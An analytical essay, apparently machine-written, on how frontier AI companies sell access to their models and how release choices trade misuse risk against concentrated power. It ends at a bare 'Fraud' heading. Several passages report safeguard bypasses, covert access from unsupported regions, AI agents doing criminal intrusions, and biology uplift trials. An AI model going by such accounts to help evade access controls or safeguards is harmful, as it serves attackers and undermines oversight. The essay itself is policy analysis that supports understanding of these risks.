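# Selling frontier AI systems: how release and access policy affects misuse and the concentration of power

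## What is sold, to whom, and what can go wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models sell access by subscription to people and firms, and by metered use to software developers. Each company must therefore decide who may buy its strongest model and how much of the model's ability each buyer gets. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help the bank repair the flaw or help a thief exploit it, and both can get the model if it is sold widely. Selling only to selected buyers keeps this ability from the thief, but also from every bank the company did not select.

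On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic put one model on sale as two products with different safeguards, the measures that stop or detect harmful use. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When these flagged a request on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they diverted it to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 ran with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could buy it. Anthropic supplied it in collaboration with the US government through Project Glasswing, its partner program for defensive security work.

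Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Anthropic separated the two groups of buyers by its view of who they were, not by price. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions with the public product, Fable 5, involved no diversion, and in those sessions buyers got effectively the same performance as from the restricted product, Mythos 5.

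### From internal use to open weights

An AI model is essentially a file of weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model. Fable 5's customers have hosted access, which means they use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the provider's computers. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, whether or not it also releases the training data and code.

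*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) explains why it matters who holds a model's weights. Weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer that hosts a model can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane's term "structured access" covers arrangements that limit what a user can do with a system and also stop the user from escaping those limits by modifying or rebuilding it. The limits are worth little without that protection, because a user who has the file can remove any filter inside it. Publishing only part of a system does not solve the problem either. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could get no text from it as released, but those who found substitute code online could use it without limits.

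*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and other components. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to study and harder for its developer to control. Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale because it is a timetable for moving along it and could end at any level. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with either hosting or download. Four positions cover most of the options for selling frontier models.

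| Position | Choose buyers | Monitor use | Update safeguards | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No outside buyers | Yes | Yes | Nothing to withdraw |
| Vetted partners, hosted | Yes, one by one | Yes, with known users | Yes | Yes, for one partner or all |
| Public hosted access | Mostly by banning accounts after the fact | Yes, across far more accounts | Yes | Yes |
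| Open weights | No, beyond license terms that are hard to enforce | Only where a hosting service cooperates | Only in new versions; old copies stay as they are | No |

The controls in the hosted rows have some effect, but people can get around them. Solaiman notes that approved users can share screens and passwords with people the provider has not approved. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy somewhat. At the June launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current public version, 30 days is now the default, but eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

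A developer can withdraw access to a model quickly. On June 12, three days after the launch, a US export-control order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

No developer could have done this with published weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a developer can ask download sites to stop distributing a file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy, limit its rate of use, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or retire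 the model. They add that a safety evaluation applies only to the file the developer tested, and other people will soon be running altered versions that nobody has tested.

### Four decisions inside one sale

Arguments over "open" and "closed" models conflate several choices that a seller can make separately: who may buy, which capabilities each buyer gets, on what terms, and whether the seller can later reverse the decision. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly distinguishes the part of a model that a developer shares (weights, code, outputs), what a user may do with it (query it, inspect it, train it further), and who gets this access, from company staff and government institutes to the general public.

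The June launch shows that choosing who gets a model and choosing which capabilities they get are separate decisions. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the model with the cybersecurity safeguards off. For a small number of biology researchers, it planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Both groups had to pass vetting, and neither was to get a model with both sets of safeguards off. A program that screens buyers only for trustworthiness would have missed this distinction, because a trustworthy virologist has no particular need for a tool that can break into computers.

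Terms include price, data retention and rules on use. When OpenAI first sold its GPT-3 models, it considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. Shevlane uses the example to show that a host can enforce such distinctions without building them into the model, because it can watch how customers use the service and block those who break the rules.

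When nobody knows what a model can do, there is good reason to restrict access first, because that decision is easier to reverse. A seller that starts too cautiously can admit more buyers later, but a developer that publishes weights too early cannot recall the copies. Kembery and colleagues report that experts also consider centralized power hard to reverse, which weakens this argument. The seller can always widen access, but it may not want to once it and its partners benefit from exclusive access.

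### Misuse, concentration and the baseline

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause serious harm. Software attacks are the plainest example. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that turns a flaw into a working attack) for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. A disclosed flaw stays open on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix, so an attacker with such a tool could start attacking those machines within the hour.

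*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model and its components increases. The study drew on a working group, a survey, expert interviews and staff research, so its conclusion rests on informed judgment rather than measurements of harm. The direction of the effect is still hard to dispute, because wider access brings in more hostile users and deeper access gives each of them more ways around the safeguards.

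Concentration risk is the risk that control of advanced AI gives a few companies, officials or states power that others cannot check. In June 2026, a hospital network or foreign bank that wanted Mythos 5 for its own defense had to wait for Anthropic, in consultation with the US government, to grant it access, and Anthropic had no clear timeline for making the model more widely available. Developers also control what a model will do for people who can buy it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of closed models alone decide which behavior is acceptable, and that these decisions matter more as people come to rely on the models for information and communication.

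A policy that lowers the risk of misuse can raise the risk of concentrated power, and vice versa, because both depend on the same controls. To keep a dangerous capability from unknown buyers, someone must hold the model, choose the buyers and monitor them. This gives the holder an advantage over anyone without access and some power over the buyers. Publishing the weights removes that gatekeeper, but also removes the means of stopping abuse. Public hosted access is a compromise that leaves some of each risk in place, because many people can use the model but the host still controls it. On June 12, for example, all of Fable 5's customers lost access at the same time.

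Shevlane, however, doubts that spreading a technology spreads power to the same degree. Open release lets each person use the system but gives them no influence over how others use it, and those who already have legal authority, data or money may gain the most. When handcuffs became widely available, for example, the power to arrest did not spread with them. Shevlane admits the example is crude, and it fits surveillance tools better than a general-purpose model that a small firm can use to write software or secure its network. But it does show that wider access does not automatically equalize power. And if attackers can get much the same help elsewhere, restricting access concentrates power while preventing little misuse.

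Whether they can is a question about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open weights, taking closed models and older technology such as web search as the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on open AI, summarizes their method in six steps:

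1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that past studies had mostly not assessed the marginal risk clearly. That finding dates from February 2024 and concerns far weaker models, so it has held up less well than their method of assessing marginal risk.

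In the June suspension, for example, the export-control order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass was real but its marginal risk was close to zero. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the result covers only one bypass. A broader one might have exposed abilities that no weaker model has.

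Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release decision, but it can hide the effect of a series of them. Each release raises the baseline, so a seller who compares each new model with the best one already available may find a small addition every time, even as the total capability in public hands grows substantially.

### How sellers arrived at the present arrangement

Developers tried most of these positions within a few years. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use for fake news, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure, since users could freely modify each version once they had it, and the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers use it through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly to limit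 misuse. Large companies mostly moved toward closed release after GPT-2, as Solaiman documents, while organizations founded on openness kept publishing their models. Two attempts to restrict access to weights failed. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release in 2022, and in 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered only to researchers who applied, spread across the internet within about a week. Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for general download that summer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model whose step-by-step reasoning was close to the level of OpenAI's best public model at the time, under a license that let anyone use and modify it.

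In December 2026 the two American companies sell their flagships on nearly identical terms. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to individual subscribers, teams and enterprises, and to developers directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. According to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), OpenAI charges developers the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and includes it in paid ChatGPT plans; the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. Both companies have restricted access to their most dangerous capabilities. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programs for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Mythos is again the same underlying model as Fable and costs the same. OpenAI launched the earlier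 GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days, and reserved its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other firms favor open weights, including Nvidia and Meta, according to Toh and Jain. Public repositories now hold millions of models, many of them modified copies of relatively few original releases.

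## Why AI companies sell widely

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their flagship models to almost anyone who can pay because each has a huge computing bill, most of which doesn't depend on how many customers it has. A developer pays for research and training before it makes its first sale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and only $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. Its revenue in those six months was about $16.3 billion, so computing to serve customers took about 15 cents of each dollar. Refusing an average customer would therefore have left Anthropic with about 85 cents less for salaries, research and the next model for every dollar that customer would have paid.

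### Paying for the next model

A developer whose sales don't cover its costs has to raise the difference from investors. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that reached the press rather than on a public filing. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

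| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) | Loss of $567 million |
| Share listing | Delayed until 2027 | Trading since November 19 |

OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and the press reported them. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports the loss, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) makes clear that it is an adjusted figure. Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also reports an adjusted result, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges. On that basis, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, or roughly $2.5 billion.

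Google is harder to compare because it sells its models as part of a much larger search, advertising and cloud business. That business also provides money that its rivals have to raise or earn from AI. Even so, Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave as a reason Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

Investors have put very large sums into AI companies, expecting them to grow. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

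However, Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to demand more sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

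The stronger pressure on Anthropic to sell widely comes from its spending commitments. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could afford to hold a model back for weeks or even months. Holding models back for years while rivals kept selling would be harder to afford.

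### Customers who can leave

Business customers can change suppliers quickly, and market share can shift a lot within a year. Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI rose from less than 30% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 63% a year later. It then stopped rising because OpenAI grew slightly faster over the summer. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products.

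In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's and partly to problems with data retention. The 30-day retention rule was a safeguard, which Anthropic has since relaxed for eligible customers. Mowshowitz's explanation is one interpretation of a single quarter, and seasonal demand may also have contributed. But a seller loses sales when large customers dislike a safeguard, and it loses more when a rival offers a similar model without one.

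Competition also pushes prices down. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI also cut prices aggressively. A company that earns less per request must sell more requests to pay for the same research.

A few buyers have unusual influence. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue passed through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. If one seller refuses a large buyer, another can supply it immediately. When OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day, according to the investor Tunguz.

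Wide use also helps a developer improve its product. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, it wanted to learn whether its new safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. A seller with millions of users can discover more of a model's failures than a few selected partners would reveal. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI opposed making such previews a routine response to government requests, arguing that this process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The argument has merit, since defenders lose out when they have to wait, but one would also expect it from a company losing as much money as OpenAI.

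Some companies profit from wide use without charging for the model. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it now earns money from people who pay nothing. Nvidia, which makes the chips that run AI models, has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. Tunguz sees this as a defense against Nvidia's own cloud customers, because if anyone can download a good model, a few AI companies cannot control the whole market for running models.

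### A two-company example

Competition can lead companies to sell widely even when restricting access would be better overall, counting the harm to outsiders. In an invented example, two companies have equally good models. If both sell widely, each earns 10. If both restrict access, each earns 8. If only one sells widely, it takes many of the other's customers and earns 14, while the other earns 3. Each company that sells widely also causes 6 of harm to outsiders, such as businesses that attackers break into with the model's help.

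What a company is left with depends on how much of its own harm it has to pay for:

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Pays for none | Pays for a tenth | Pays for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell widely | Sell widely | 10 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Sell widely | Restrict | 14 | 13.4 | 8 |
| Restrict | Sell widely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrict | Restrict | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If companies pay for a tenth of the harm, each does better by selling, whatever the other does. If its rival sells, a company gets 9.4 by selling and 3 by restricting. If its rival restricts, it gets 13.4 by selling and 8 by restricting. So both sell, and outsiders suffer 12 of harm, of which the companies pay for 1.2.

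Suppose a court now makes each company pay for all of its harm. If the rival sells, selling still brings 4 and restricting only 3. If the rival restricts, the company gets 8 either way. Selling is never worse and sometimes better, so both sell and get 4 each, half of what they would get if both restricted. Both could also settle on restricting, since neither would gain by switching to selling. But neither would lose by switching, so a company with any doubt about its rival would sell.

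Full liability fails to prevent wide selling here because a company that sells widely hurts its rival as well as outsiders. If the rival is already selling widely, a company that joins in raises its own profit from 3 to 10 and lowers the rival's from 14 to 10. The two companies together gain only 3, while outsiders suffer another 6 of harm. The company pays for that harm but not for its rival's loss of 4, so it still comes out ahead by 1. To make restriction the better choice whatever the rival does, the legal charge for selling widely would have to exceed 7, which is over a sixth more than the harm.

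A rule that binds both companies would give them 8 each without such a penalty. If they pay for a tenth of the harm, they get 9.4 each when both sell, so they would lobby against the rule. If they pay for more than a third, both do better under the rule. Liability can therefore give companies a reason to accept a shared rule, which protects each from being the only one to hold back. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree privately to limit sales, so a government would probably have to make or approve the rule.

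The numbers in this example were chosen to make the point, and the result depends on several assumptions. The example leaves out what buyers gain from wide access. If that gain came to more than 8 in total, two wide sales would be better for society than joint restriction. It also leaves out the power that restriction gives the two sellers, and the possibility that a third company outside the rule could take the customers and cause the harm anyway. The companies in the example choose only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and could each hold back for as long as the other does. The example also assumes that courts can measure the harm and trace it to the right model, which would be difficult after a real cyberattack. Finally, it assumes that the second wide sale does as much harm as the first, but the second adds little if attackers can already get everything they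 need from one company's model.

### What developers say they will do if a rival goes first

Developers have written this last point into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025 and that nine of these described conditions for halting a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reads, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks.

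Version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

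The 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a looser clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 it replaced this text with a third version, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Mowshowitz found the same division in the October prospectus, where Anthropic says it will host embedded outside evaluators on its own but considers the rest of its plan for "Pacing the Frontier" useful only if the whole industry takes part.

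Google DeepMind took a similar view in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for all developers, because these protections benefit society much less if only some developers adopt them.

These clauses make sense where relaxing a safeguard adds little risk. Their weakness is that the company judging whether a rival's model is comparable will earn more if it says yes. Two developers with such clauses could also take turns relaxing their safeguards, each citing the other's latest release. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can remain slightly more protective while both lower their standards. Some developers say that certain protections work only if everyone adopts them, which is the situation in the two-company example. For those protections, a shared rule would do more than a voluntary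 framework.

### Reasons to sell less

Several commercial forces discourage AI companies from selling widely. One is the shortage of computing capacity, which the policy writer Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects to make access to frontier models scarce and selective. An AI company has to run its model on expensive chips for every request, whereas a software company can sell another license at almost no cost. Chips that serve one customer cannot serve another at the same time, so when capacity runs short, a new customer may displace an existing one. Leicht doesn't expect efficiency gains to solve this, because they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest models need more computing than before. A foreign government or a small firm therefore gets little bargaining power from being willing to buy.

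Anthropic's third-quarter results support part of this argument. The average customer may have been cheap to serve in the first half of the year, but extra capacity was expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and this was a main reason for its operating loss. Some of that capacity may have gone to research, but Anthropic paid a premium rather than settle for the capacity it had, and revenue from customer use kept growing.

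Flagship models have also become cheaper per token; Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5 did in June. So far, the shortage has reduced profits more than it has restricted access. If it gets worse, sellers will have reason to favor the customers who pay most, who are not necessarily the least likely to misuse the model.

Sellers also fear that customers will copy their models. A competitor with open access to a model can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Leicht argues that a developer cannot recover its research costs if it has only about six months before someone copies the result, and expects stricter identity checks and narrower access to follow. This gives sellers a commercial reason to exclude some buyers, but it applies more to rival developers than to criminals.

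A developer may also profit more from using a model than from selling it, and the most valuable use could be building the next model. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently" reach the point its own policy defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI. The more a model speeds up research, the more a developer gives up by renting out the chips that run it. A developer could also keep its best model in-house for a few months to gain a head start on everyone, including its customers. But it would still have to pay for its computing in the meantime, and for now sales cover much of that cost.

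Companies do sometimes turn down revenue. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese-controlled companies could still buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not sell, wherever the buyer operates. It argued that such companies could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to help China's military or to build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

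Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $1.4 billion, so at that rate the loss came to a few percent of a year's sales. The ban shows that a developer can refuse paying customers without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It was a relatively easy case, though, because some of the excluded firms were potential competitors and the chips that had served them could serve others. A seller can also apply an ownership rule before it takes any money, while it often discovers misuse only afterwards. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on first-half revenue alone.

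## How broad access leads to misuse

How much misuse a sale adds depends on four quantities: how many people can use the model, what share of them intend serious harm, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage each success does. Multiplying them gives the extra harm to expect:

extra harm = N × m × (p₁ − p₀) × D

N is the number of people with access, and m is the share of them who intend serious harm. A person with that intent succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. D is the average damage per success. Researchers call the increase from p₀ to p₁ "uplift" and often report it as a ratio, so a rise from 1% to 3% is a threefold uplift.

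### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a model to 100 million people, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to do serious harm. Without the model, 1% of those 100 would succeed, and with it, 3% do. The sale therefore raises the number who succeed from one to three.

Now suppose the company sells the same model to only 10,000 vetted users.

| | Public sale | Vetted users |
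|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Malicious users, at one in a million | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected successes without the model | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected successes with the model | 3 | 0.0003 |
| Extra successes | 2 | 0.0002 |

The vetted sale has about a one-in-5,000 chance of leading to a single extra success, even if vetting removes nobody. Even if malicious people were so good at passing the vetting that they made up one in 10,000 vetted users, the sale would add only 0.02 successes on average, a hundredth of what the public sale adds.

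The company can change N by choosing how widely to sell, m by vetting buyers, and p₁ by adding safeguards that withhold the most dangerous help. It has little influence over p₀, which depends on what people can do without the model. D depends mostly on how well victims have protected themselves, although a host that monitors its users may stop an attack before it spreads.

Malicious people whom the company turns away may still attack. In the example, they succeed 1% of the time without any model, so one attack succeeds under either policy. If they can get a weaker model elsewhere that raises their success rate to 2.5%, restricting access prevents only 0.5 of the two extra successes.

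Whether two extra successes are tolerable depends on D. If each costs its victims $1 million, the benefits to 100 million customers probably outweigh the harm. If each causes an epidemic that kills a million people, even the 0.0002 extra successes expected from the vetted sale mean an average of 200 deaths.

The four quantities also affect one another. Easy access may tempt people who would never have looked for such a tool, which raises m. A model can also make each success more damaging. If it doubled the damage per success as well as tripling the success rate, total damage would rise from one unit to six, so the public sale would add five units instead of two.

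### Opportunistic and sophisticated misusers

Malicious users differ in how far they will go to get a model. Opportunists take whatever is easy to get, so a ban or a vetting form may be enough to make them give up or settle for a weaker tool. Sophisticated users, such as intelligence services and established criminal groups, can usually work around these barriers with stolen accounts, resellers, rival models or their own experts.

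Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes such a workaround. A platform gave dozens of life-science researchers, some with ties to military institutions, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and later sent sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

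Limits sometimes hinder sophisticated users too. A scientist planning bird-flu experiments also gained access from an unsupported region, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models helped mainly with clerical tasks.

Stopping opportunists can prevent most incidents without preventing most of the damage. Suppose that 90 of the 100 malicious users in the example are opportunists and 10 are sophisticated actors, and that a restriction stops only the opportunists from using the model. The restriction then prevents 1.8 of the two extra successes. But if a sophisticated actor's success does 100 times as much damage as an opportunist's, the restriction prevents only about 8% of the extra damage.

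Technical skill is becoming a poor way to tell these groups apart, because a model can supply it. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a skilled attacker. They describe a lone hacktivist with stolen access keys who attacked several victims in a campaign that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Persistent people with a choice of suppliers are hard to exclude, and a beginner with a stolen key may be one of them.

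### Cyberattacks

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, with 69% using Claude to develop tools such as malware and only 6.5% using it to move through a network they had already entered.

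The rise is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim still gets attention. That makes sense for an early-warning system, but the scores therefore do not measure successful attacks.

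Individual cases better show the speed and scale of misuse. Anthropic describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one break-in, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations and used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Groups like these broke into networks before they had AI, so the model may have increased the number and size of their attacks more than the chance that any one would succeed.

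The security firm VulnCheck tracks which recorded software flaws attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of recorded flaws grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of exploited to recorded flaws fell to 1.4%. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

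AI appears to help people find more flaws, but attackers don't seem to favor flaws found this way. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). Rapid7, another security firm, similarly found that new severe flaws doubled in a year to 8,539 a quarter, while newly exploited ones held steady at about 40.

These figures count against the idea that AI has already set off a wave of attacks, but Garrity's count of exploited flaws still rose. If the share of flaws that are exploited stopped falling and stayed at 1.4%, a doubling of recorded flaws would double the exploited ones too. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, though the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck also counts flaws rather than victims, and attackers can use one flaw against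 thousands of organizations, or use stolen passwords and need no new flaw.

### Biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That knowledge may not help a beginner in the laboratory, and researchers have since tested this in controlled trials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared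 with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small harmful effect and a substantial helpful one, but makes a fivefold gain very unlikely for those models and users. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

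*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also tested beginners on a laboratory task. With ten participants, it could show only a trend in favor of AI, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes in comparing such studies.

Models help much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did with them,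 so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, who knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online. Even so, their result differs greatly from the laboratory trial's. Answering questions and planning experiments are only part of making a biological weapon. If only 7% of novices can do the laboratory work, even perfect planning cannot raise their overall chance above 7%. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute seem to have reasoned similarly. They predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only about double.

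Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The researchers whom Anthropic caught evading its controls were working scientists, several with access to well-equipped laboratories. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It takes their cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that an attack is imminent. But if such a scientist did intend harm, the manual work that stopped most of the novices would be much less of an obstacle.

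### Fraud

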